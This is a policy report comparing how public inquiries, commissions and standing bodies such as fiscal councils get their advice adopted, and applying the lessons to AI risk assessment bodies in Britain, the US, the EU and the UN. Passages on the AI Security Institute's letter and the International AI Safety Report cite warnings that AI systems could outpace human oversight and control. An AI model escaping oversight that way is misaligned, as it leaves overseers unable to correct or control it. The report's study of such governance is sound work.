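The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) examined ten of the 26 inquiries that had started and finished since 2005. Eight of the ten made 620 recommendations in total, and the auditors estimated the government's response from public sources.

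| Government's response | Under the Inquiries Act (6 inquiries, 468 recommendations) | Non-statutory (2 inquiries, 152 recommendations) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 44% | 51% |
| Accepted in principle or in part, or left to wider reform | 34% | 28% |
| Rejected | 2% | 22% |
| No clear response | 20% | 0% |

Recommendations from inquiries held under the Inquiries Act were not accepted more often in this small sample. Almost all the recommendations without a reply came from the Leveson Inquiry into the press, which made 92. Ministers answered every recommendation from the two non-statutory inquiries, but two are too few to show that ministers treat that type better. The act does not require a response of any kind, as Ireton (2025) points out in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*.

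Accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which the government set up after a nurse was convicted of murdering babies, reviewed 29 earlier inquiries. Its lawyers found that the authorities had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, about 22 percent, according to *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report from the Institute for Government think tank.

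That figure is a minimum, because the lawyers marked a recommendation as implemented only if they could find public evidence of it (Thirlwall Inquiry, 2024). They left the entry blank if the government had rejected the recommendation, the work was unfinished, or there was too little evidence to tell.

The health department and NHS England later reviewed the list again and added more categories, including "superseded". They applied that label to a recommendation for a regulator of NHS managers, made by the 2001 inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol. The government had preferred a code of conduct. The same entry in the Thirlwall Inquiry table records that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate managers, so a recommendation can be classed as superseded while ministers are still working out how to adopt it.

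### Australia, Canada and Norway

The choice of assessor can affect a commission's measured implementation rate as much as the government's conduct does. In 1991 an Australian royal commission on Aboriginal deaths in custody made 339 recommendations. In a 2018 review for the Australian government, the consultants Deloitte judged that governments had fully or mostly implemented 78 percent of them. A group of academics disputed this, partly because Deloitte had relied on governments' accounts of their own work. In Canada the Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre, counted 13 of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's 94 calls to action (14 percent) as complete in 2023, eight years after the commission reported. Neither assessor was neutral, and the two commissions asked for different things, so these figures don't show which country acts more on its commissions' recommendations.

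Research on Norway's official commissions has concentrated on who sits on them. Johan Christensen and Stine Hesstvedt assembled data on more than 1,500 commissions since the 1970s and found that academics held a growing share of the seats. Norwegian ministries publish the reports in a numbered series and normally invite written comments before proposing a law. Custom therefore guarantees a temporary commission publicity, but publication alone doesn't show how often governments adopt its advice.

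### Why some recommendations lasted

The US Commission on National Security/21st Century warned in January 2001 that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The press barely covered the report and the new administration largely ignored it, according to Tama's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the commission's chairs to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The attacks changed how Congress treated the report, whose authors, text and legal basis had stayed the same.

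Unanimity also seems to help, because politicians can take a report signed by people from both parties as evidence that the proposal is safe to support. But more than two-thirds of Tama's panels were unanimous, so unanimity alone can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Tutchings, who studied more than 100 American commissions, found that their contribution to policy fell sharply as their membership became more diverse. Mixed panels may find it harder to agree, even if their agreement is more persuasive.

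Ireton advises inquiries to make a small number of focused recommendations, each addressed to a named department. British acceptance rates support this advice only in part. The government accepted all three recommendations from the Azelle Rodney Inquiry into a police shooting. But it accepted a larger share of the Mid Staffordshire Inquiry's 290 recommendations on deaths and poor care at a hospital trust (69 percent) than of the Harris Review's 108 on deaths in custody (42 percent).

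Some members keep campaigning after their commission ends. Members of the 9/11 Commission raised private money and in 2005 published grades for the government's progress. Sir Robert Francis, who chaired the Mid Staffordshire Inquiry, continued to promote its findings. The Civil Service World article *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* praises such chairs but describes their need to speak out as a weakness of the system.

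Having someone inside government responsible for following up matters at least as much. After the Robb–Silberman report, Bush ordered agency heads to tell his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, how they would carry out each of its 74 proposals. She met them repeatedly over the following months and pressed those who resisted. After the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, the health department worked through all 290 recommendations in weekly ministerial meetings.

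### The Pensions Commission

Tony Blair's government created the Pensions Commission without legislation, announcing it in December 2002. Its three members were Adair Turner, a former head of the employers' organisation CBI, Jeannie Drake, a trade union leader, and John Hills, a professor of social policy. The government asked them whether Britain's voluntary system of private pensions was working, or whether saving should be compulsory.

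The commission spent nearly two years establishing the facts before recommending anything. In its first report, in October 2004, it argued that as people lived longer the country would have to accept poorer pensioners, higher taxes, more saving, later retirement or some mixture of these. Critics of a proposal in the second report, a year later, therefore had to say which of the other options they preferred.

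The second report proposed that employers automatically enrol their staff in a pension and contribute to it, with employees free to opt out. It also proposed a more generous state pension that would rise with earnings, and a gradual increase in the state pension age. Gordon Brown, then chancellor, had doubts about the cost, and a letter raising them reached the press days before the report was published.

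Parliament nonetheless legislated for the earnings link and a higher pension age in 2007, and for automatic enrolment in 2008. Labour lost power in 2010, before enrolment began. The new coalition government ordered a short review, which backed the plan, and the first employers started enrolling staff in 2012. The share of eligible employees saving in a workplace pension rose from about 55 percent that year to nearly 90 percent in 2021.

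The commission had no statute, no power to demand evidence and no right to a reply, but its main idea survived both a sceptical chancellor and a change of government. It is also an exception to Tama's pattern because no disaster or scandal prompted it, although many employers were closing their pension schemes at the time. Its members were unanimous and its question was narrow. Drake, one of the commissioners, also helped to put the plan into practice by joining the board of the public body that prepared the new national pension scheme.

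### Simpson–Bowles

In January 2010, the US Senate voted 53 to 46 for a bill to create a fiscal commission whose plan Congress would have had to put to a vote, but the bill needed 60 votes and failed. President Obama then created a similar body, the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform, by executive order, with the former Republican senator Alan Simpson and the Democrat Erskine Bowles as its chairs. The commission reported in December 2010.

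The order required 14 of the 18 members to approve the final recommendations. The chairs' plan to reduce deficits by nearly $4 trillion by 2020 through spending cuts and higher tax revenue got 11 votes. The members of Congress on the commission were much less willing to agree than the other members.

| Members | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Senators | 5 | 1 |
| Members of the House of Representatives | 1 | 5 |
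| Obama's appointees from outside Congress | 5 | 1 |

John Spratt, the only House member on Obama's fiscal commission to vote for its proposals, had lost his seat the month before. Tama argues that a split was predictable with 12 sitting legislators on the panel, and that Obama would have done better to appoint respected former members of Congress. He also blames the lack of a sense of crisis and the proposals' direct effect on living standards. Alan Greenspan's commission on Social Security, the public pension system, did lead to a deal in the early 1980s, but the system was then about to run short of money.

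The rejected bill set the same threshold of 14 votes, so a statute would probably not have saved the plan. Congress did create by law another commission of the time, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, a majority of its members refused to meet the reporting deadline that the law set.

In March 2011, 64 senators signed a letter urging Obama to back measures like those Simpson and Bowles had proposed. A year later the House rejected a budget modelled on their plan by 382 votes to 38.

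### Who checks afterwards

McKee and colleagues note that Britain had five prime ministers, and the department responsible had seven secretaries of state, during the seven years of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry into a fire that killed 72 people. The minister who receives a report is therefore often not the one who asked for it, and the inquiry closes once it has reported. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* found that only six of 68 inquiries since 1990 had dedicated follow-up from a parliamentary select committee.

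Mid Staffordshire was one of the six and got more attention than any other. The government accepted the recommendations of that inquiry and of one into maternity care at Morecambe Bay, but nine or more years later an expert panel working for MPs concluded that overall progress required improvement, The Independent reported.

An inquiry can apply pressure while it exists. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse gave institutions six months to publish plans for carrying out its interim recommendations, and could use its statutory power to compel a witness statement from any that did not respond. Ireton describes how these powers lapsed when the inquiry ended. Its chair, Alexis Jay, then proposed a small independent group to continue the monitoring, but the government did not respond.

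In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent joint committee of both Houses to monitor what happened to accepted inquiry recommendations and publish a tracker. In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), the UK government accepted six of the Lords committee's nine recommendations, left Parliament to decide on the monitoring committee, and would not commit to changing the law. Ireton reported in September 2025 that Parliament had not set up the monitoring committee.

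The Lords committee was itself temporary and ceased to exist when it published its report, so it had to ask another committee to follow up its recommendations. It repeated many recommendations that an earlier Lords committee had made in 2014. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that the government had fulfilled none of the commitments it had made since 2014 to improve inquiries, such as publishing guidance for chairs. In March 2026 a minister told the Lords that a handbook would appear "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2026).

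The government has acted on one related idea from the Grenfell inquiry, a public record of recommendations and official responses, but by December 2025 it had progress dashboards for only four inquiries. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) proposes a Council of Inquiries that would review implementation and report to Parliament.

Australia has gone further by appointing independent monitors to check how inquiry recommendations are carried out. A royal commission recommended one after the 2009 bushfires in Victoria. The monitor, Neil Comrie, had a staff of four and reported to the state parliament for four years. His team visited sites instead of relying on written assurances, and each agency named a senior official to deal with him. Ireton reports that monitors have in some cases achieved full implementation of the accepted recommendations, but part of her evidence is Comrie's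 own testimony. The Lords committee thought the model worked well but preferred a parliamentary committee because each monitor covers only one inquiry, according to a member in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Inquiries* (2025).

A public inquiry into a costly renewable heating scheme recommended that the Northern Ireland Audit Office, a permanent statutory body, check progress on its findings. The office now reports publicly on that progress.

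### Comparing temporary and standing bodies

A 45 percent adoption rate is not comparable to the use of a fiscal council's forecast, because nobody accepts or rejects a forecast line by line. But the two kinds of body have four outcomes in common.

| Outcome | Temporary commissions | Standing statutory bodies | Better record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Usual, but slow: the 26 British inquiries took 40 months on average | Often a legal duty with fixed dates, though not in every country | Standing |
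| Reply by government | Clear answer to 85% of recommendations in the British sample, with no legal duty | From full replies in Spain, where the law requires them, to none in Greece | Unclear |
| Adoption of recommendations | 45% accepted outright in Britain; about half implemented for the best-placed US commissions | 11 of 20 accepted outright in an Australian climate review; few in Spain | Unclear |
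| Follow-up after five years | Six of 68 British inquiries received dedicated scrutiny | The body can check for itself and repeat its advice | Standing |

Recommendations also differ in difficulty. The Australian government accepted technical changes to emissions reporting, whereas Spain's AIReF asks ministers to spend less. A fairer match for a commission is a standing body that makes one-off proposals, such as the Law Commission, a statutory body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. Governments have implemented about two-thirds of its reports in whole or in part. This looks better than the record of Wolanin's commissions, half of which had an important recommendation acted on. But the Law Commission normally takes on a project only if the minister responsible has shown a serious intention to reform that area, so it rarely advises a government that has no interest in the subject.

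Temporary commissions have also changed policy after a change of government. Pierre Trudeau's Liberals appointed Canada's Macdonald Commission in 1982. In 1985 it recommended free trade with the United States to Brian Mulroney's Conservatives, who negotiated an agreement that took effect in 1989. Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that reported in 2006, but Obama adopted them. In both cases the later leader chose to use the report and was not obliged to respond to it. By contrast, ministers closed Australia's Climate Commission before a more sympathetic government could return to power.

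### New questions and recurring ones

A common argument is that temporary bodies suit new questions and permanent bodies suit recurring ones. A commission can choose its members for the subject and stop when it has an answer. A standing body keeps its data and models and can check whether its earlier advice worked.

British pensions fit this pattern. A commission settled the one-off choice of whether to enrol workers automatically. The question of how the pension age should change as people live longer comes up every few years, and the commission recommended a permanent successor to monitor such matters. The government declined to create one, but the Pensions Act 2014 requires ministers to review the pension age at least every six years, with an independent report each time. In 2025 another Labour government revived the Pensions Commission to look at low saving, with Drake among its members.

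British governments have treated recurring problems in hospitals as a series of new ones, and successive inquiries have made similar recommendations. The Lords committee heard that carrying out the 2001 Bristol proposals might have made the later deaths in Mid Staffordshire less likely, though nobody can test that. England has had a permanent statutory investigator of healthcare safety, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, since 2023. It has warned that hospitals receive too many uncoordinated recommendations to act on. In 2025 the government announced plans to move its work into the care regulator.

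The Simpson–Bowles commission fits the pattern less well. The federal deficit is a recurring question, and the CBO was already publishing projections of it. But the commission's job was to broker a deal between the parties, which a non-partisan forecaster cannot do. A temporary panel was a reasonable choice for that job, but it failed.

The bodies that governments closed provide some support for the argument. The Office of Technology Assessment, New Zealand's Productivity Commission and Canada's National Round Table were permanent, but they mostly produced studies of one subject after another, so a government could close them without disrupting its yearly routine. The CBO, the OBR and the CPB produce figures that legislators or ministers need for each budget, and all three are still operating. A regular role in the budget is not reliable protection, though, since Hungary's first Fiscal Council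 also commented on each budget and lost its staff within two years.

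## Where the bodies that assess AI risk stand today

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government team that would test advanced AI models and study their risks. Three years later, both still lack a founding act, so a statute can't explain why their fortunes have diverged sharply. The European Union wrote its arrangements into law, and the United Nations created a panel by resolution.

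Bodies that assess AI risk have a less settled subject than fiscal councils do. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Anyone can compare a budget forecast with the result a year later, but a warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may never be tested so clearly. The assessors also depend on private companies, many of them foreign, for access to the models, whereas a fiscal council mostly needs data from its own government.

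| Body | Founding instrument | Access to models | Publication | Money | Who chooses its head or members | Duty on others to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | Government decision, 2023 | Voluntary | No guarantee, but publishes regularly | About $80 million a year | Government | None |
| Commerce Department centre, US | Government decision, 2023 | Voluntary | No guarantee; stopped by August 2026 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Government; no permanent head | None |
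| AI Office, EU | Commission decision, then AI Act, 2024 | Can demand it | Commission decides | Commission budget | Commission | Developers must comply or risk fines |
| Scientific panel, EU | AI Act, 2024 | Through the AI Office | Act does not require it to publish alerts | Commission budget | Commission | Commission may act on an alert |
| Scientific panel on AI, UN | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | None of its own | Yearly report | UN support | General Assembly | None |
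| International AI Safety Report | Summit agreement, 2023 | None of its own | Chair and writers control the content | UK government supports the secretariat | Host government chose the chair | None |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023. When a minister described this history to a House of Lords committee, the chair complained of "continual name changes", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The name changed again in 2025, under Labour, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the department responsible linked the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics had seen signs that the government was losing interest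 in AI safety. Ministers could change the institute's focus without a vote in parliament because no act had set its task.

The government also needed no act of Parliament to move the institute. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute was transferred to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The Institute for Government called the break-up a mistake because spreading the old department's work across three others would make coordination harder. At the end of November the institute's website still listed it under the old department.

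An earlier plan would have given the institute more distance from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the department wanted a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which a department funds but does not run day to day. No such law followed.

#### What it has produced

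The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It publishes research regularly. One recent study found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as top closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Another study, on how chatbots persuade people, appeared in the journal *Science*.

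Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also say that national institutes elsewhere, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect, and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. Their article is sympathetic, and its figure on vulnerabilities, taken from the annual report of the institute's former parent department, does not show how many of the flaws the developers fixed.

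#### Access by consent

The institute relies on developers' consent to test their models. Narayan (2025), then a junior minister, said in the October 2025 written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 in voluntary collaboration with developers.

The arrangement has worked unevenly. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried by press reports that the institute could not get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the leading companies before they released their models, including Anthropic on its Mythos model, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Two months later the committee warned that Britain's AI strategy might depend on access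 to American models that Britain did not control, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026).

That warning proved accurate within three months. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked leading companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access resumed after 17 days. The interruption came from a foreign government's request, not from a dispute with the companies or opposition from British ministers, and the institute had no legal right to access that it could invoke.

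A right in British law probably would not have settled the matter. The OBR's right to information binds the Treasury, which answers to the same parliament that passed the act. Many of the companies that make the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, and if a White House request conflicted with a British statute, an American company might well follow the request. A statute would at least have made the companies' refusal unlawful in Britain, where they want to sell their products.

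The terms of access can also affect what an evaluator publishes. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and technology, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator, and it may not have been the institute, but any evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to accept its redactions.

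#### Closeness to ministers

Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both jobs gave her a direct route for taking the institute's findings to the prime minister. But it also meant that the same person helped to produce the evidence and advised on policy that the evidence might call into question. In Britain's fiscal system, different organisations do those jobs, and MPs can veto the choice of the OBR's chair.

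Parliament has much less power over the AI institute. Byrne's committee asked to meet it in July 2026 and waited almost two months for confirmation. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) told its director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". *AI adoption, safety and governance* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), the committee's programme for 13 October, lists de Zoete as a witness alongside the Cabinet Office's most senior official. The delay may have been due to disorganisation, since the institute was changing departments that summer. Even so, the institute would have found it harder to keep the committee waiting if the committee had a formal role in its appointments.

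The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, calls the institute's work invaluable but describes its limits. The institute "is not a regulator", and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get any action when its safety assessment differs from the company's. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. At least four concern information: powers to get access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and compulsory reporting of incidents. Most of the others concern the power to stop or punish, which even the strongest analytic bodies seldom have.

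A historical comparison by the minister for AI supports the committee's case. In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), by then in the cabinet, recalled that early laws protecting child workers achieved little until parliament created factory inspectors in 1833. He argued that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and named the AI Security Institute as one of Britain's. But the institute has no right of entry, while the factory inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent.

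### The letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest case of a British prime minister using the institute's work came at the end of November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The next day, Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. In the second, the directors warned that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with possibly serious consequences. They said they were highly uncertain about this.

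Burnham then set out four principles that he wants other countries to discuss when Britain leads the G20 in 2027: human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts who might work inside the companies, and the use of AI for good. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* and said the principles echoed his committee's report of 12 days earlier.

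This was remarkably quick by the standards of the fiscal bodies. The OBR's report on long-term risks has recently drawn a short written reply and no debate, while a four-page letter from the AI institute went straight into a prime minister's policy statement.

How much the letter influenced Burnham is less clear. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and he told MPs that his announcement also came out of talks with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had asked governments to step in. The timing looks planned. The directors dated their letter Sunday, the day before the hearing. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) went online at 15:14 on Monday, and the office released the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) ten minutes later. The institute probably persuaded the prime minister to some degree, and also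 gave respected support to something he had already decided to say.

Burnham chose to publish the letter, though no law required him to. If the directors had written that his own AI policy was dangerous, he could have kept the letter private. Nobody yet knows whether they would have written that or whether he would have published it. The institute's work hasn't caused that kind of conflict so far, because its findings mostly embarrass companies, whereas a fiscal council's findings embarrass the government that pays for it.

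### The American centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that follows the president's preference for the term "super intelligence". Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* describes how members of Congress tried in 2024 to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill, and urges Congress to authorise it permanently. A House committee unanimously backed a bill to do so in June 2026, but it has not become law.

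ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. The centre has also lost staff. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

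The report's most serious claim is that a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The claim rests on two former government officials, unnamed because they feared reprisals against current staff, so it is less certain than the vacancy or the end of publication. Critics worry that political appointees could change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

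The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the centre. It said that the president had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers and would ensure that the United States kept its lead. None of this explains why the reports stopped. The reason may be innocent, since a small office that loses its director and some of its staff may have nobody free to prepare reports. It may also be security. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, refers to classified benchmarking of AI under Executive Order 14409, and the government would not publish classified results. In either case outside readers see no reports, and no law obliges the centre to publish them.

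The British institute has also moved closer to the centre of power, since the Cabinet Office is at least as close to the prime minister as the Commerce Department is to the president. That closeness probably helped its letter reach Burnham. The main difference between the two countries is that the British institute kept publishing its research after the move, while the American centre did not.

The other difference is money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, thought even $20 million a year would not be enough for the centre's duties.

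Companies also give the centre access to their models voluntarily. Under Biden the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new division. In September 2026 Trump asked them to join a voluntary safety pact with "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. The companies do not necessarily want a weak centre; OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

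### Bodies with a basis in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives European officials legal powers over AI developers that the British and American testers lack. It made the AI Office, which the Commission had set up within its own administration that January, responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so they have almost no track record.

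The AI Office is a regulator inside the executive, so it is closer to a finance ministry than to a fiscal council. A separate scientific panel is responsible for independent analysis. The Commission selects the panel's members for their expertise and independence from AI developers, and the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone in their panel work.

The panel's main instrument is the "qualified alert". It can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties for the developer. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the Act does not require it to act on an alert or to explain why it hasn't. The article on alerts does not require their publication either, so the public might never learn of one. By contrast, Spanish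 ministers who reject a recommendation from AIReF must give their reasons in writing. The EU panel has better indirect access to information than any other body in the table, because the AI Office can compel disclosure, but it has a weaker claim to a reply than several of Europe's fiscal councils.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, lists the tasks of an AI safety institute and says that the science minister may run one. The institute was already operating when the act passed, and the act gives it a recognised place in law. But because the act only permits the institute to exist, a minister could presumably close it without breaching the act, so it has much less protection than it would if the act had created it.

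### The international panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them to three-year terms, which they serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel reviews existing research and issues a report every year, and the resolution asks it to avoid recommending policies. It does not test models, and governments do not have to respond to its reports.

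The International AI Safety Report has an even weaker formal basis. Governments agreed to commission it at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. According to Rowe's *AI safety report*, it called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain", with outcomes that at worst could include AI-aided terrorism or a loss of human control. The governments that back the report can comment on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what it says. This is a stronger formal guarantee of independent content than the British institute has.

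But the British institute provides the report's secretariat, so daily work on the most widely backed assessment of AI risk depends on a directorate that a prime minister could close without parliament's approval.

### Applying the IMF's independence items

The IMF's index of fiscal councils, described in the section on statistical comparisons, gives a rough way to compare these bodies with older ones. The IMF has not scored any AI body, so the scores below are this report's own. They leave out the item on economic forecasts, which has no equivalent for AI bodies, so the maximum is 6. Because some items are open to interpretation, the table gives each body a strict and a generous score.

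| Item (maximum) | UK, strict | UK, generous | US, strict | US, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal independence (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Funding (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staff (2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal access to information (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (6)** | **1** | **3** | **0** | **1** |

Under the generous scoring, British funding gets credit because the Treasury sets departments' budgets several years ahead, although ministers can move money within them. American funding gets credit because Congress names a sum for the centre as a separate budget line, which the IMF seems to treat as enough in the OBR's case. For staff, the British institute earns a point for having enough experts, and perhaps a second because its special structure lets it recruit more like a start-up. The American centre earns none, because staff have left and Obernolte has doubts about its resources.

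The invented council in the earlier example would score 4 on the same four items, despite having too few staff and no multi-year funding. Even a generous scorer could not give either AI body the two points that require legislation.

A low score does not rule out influence, as the Dutch CPB shows. But the CPB has a fixed role in the budget and has had about 80 years to build its reputation, compared with three for the British institute.

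The scores also don't reflect the most important recent changes in the United States. The centre's strict score would have been much the same in 2025, when it had a director and published its results, as in November 2026, when it had an acting head and published nothing. Its formal independence was already near the bottom of the scale, so nearly all of what it lost was actual independence and output.

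### Use and survival after three years

The British institute's work clearly has users. A prime minister has quoted it, a select committee has based much of its case on it, and other governments have copied the institute's form and adopted its software. Developers have sent the institute their models, which takes them time before a release and suggests they see some value in the tests. There is less evidence that a finding has changed a decision. The dozens of vulnerabilities come closest, but neither the institute nor the companies have published enough for an outsider to trace most of them from discovery to repair.

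In the United States, most signs that the centre's work is being used are no longer public. Congress can't cite reports that the centre does not publish. The work may still influence officials inside the government, who can read the results, but nobody outside can tell.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Names since November 2023 | AI Safety Institute, AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISSI |
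| Parties in power | Conservative, Labour | Democratic, Republican |
| Place in government | Moved to the Cabinet Office, 2026 | Still in the Commerce Department; reportedly also answers to the White House |
| Leadership, November 2026 | Two directors | Acting director |
| Public research, November 2026 | Continuing | Stopped |

Both bodies have survived a change of party. This is a little surprising given the theory section's example, which suggested that a government would close an unwelcome body that rested on a ministerial order. But that example assumed that the body's reports hurt the government, whereas an AI testing institute gives ministers technical advice, standing abroad and an answer when voters ask who is checking the companies. Closing one would also look bad while public anxiety about AI is growing. The American centre's quiet decline, whether or not anyone intended it, may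 have done the administration less political damage than closure would have.

Neither institute had legal protection, so that can't explain their fates. The gap between them follows their governments' priorities. Sunak, his Labour successors and the leaders of most British parties wanted a strong institute, and it grew. The Trump administration has taken a largely hands-off approach to AI safety, and its centre stayed small and lost its voice. This fits the hypothesis in the theory section that analysis depends on political will, but two institutes without statutes can't show what a statute would have added.

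The British institute's three-year survival is also weak evidence that it will last, because every government so far has supported it. Australia's Climate Commission, which had no founding act either, was safe only until the government that created it lost office.

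## What the evidence implies for an AI risk assessment body

Most of the evidence about statutes for analytic bodies comes from bodies that study public money. A budget office works on its own government's accounts, uses methods that economists broadly accept, and does most of its work on a yearly cycle. An AI assessor has none of these advantages, and its circumstances strengthen the case for a law in some respects and weaken it in others.

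### What carries over from budget offices

An AI assessor has to examine things that private companies own. Without legal authority, ministers usually can't order a company to open an unreleased model to government testers. This strengthens the case for a law, especially in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, and in the European Union, where few of them would want to stop selling. A smaller country's law has less power over them.

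There are no agreed measures of AI risk, and warnings about AI are hard to check against results, especially when heeding them prevents the harm. An AI assessor will therefore be slow to build the kind of reputation that protects the CPB, and needs more legal protection in the meantime. But the same uncertainty is a reason not to let a test score trigger legal consequences automatically. British ministers already treat tiny differences in the OBR's forecast as a pass or a failure, and a legal threshold based on a disputed AI test would be harder to defend.

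Some findings would be dangerous to publish, because a report showing that a model can help make a weapon may also show readers how to use it for that. A strict publication deadline like the one for Canada's PBO would not suit such work. The need for secrecy also gives a government a respectable excuse to withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing. An AI assessor therefore needs a law on publication more than a budget office does, but that law would have to be more complicated.

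The speed of change in AI weakens the case for a detailed law, because a list of tests or risks could be out of date before it takes effect. It also favours a permanent body over a temporary one, since British public inquiries have taken 40 months on average, longer than the AI Security Institute has existed.

The politics are different too, because an AI assessor's findings mostly hurt companies. Ministers who count on those companies for economic growth may side with them. The assessor therefore needs protection from the industry as well as from the government.

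### The proposals so far

The most modest American proposal is a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the Commerce Department's AI centre into law and, according to Roll Call, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Its federal testing programme was voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

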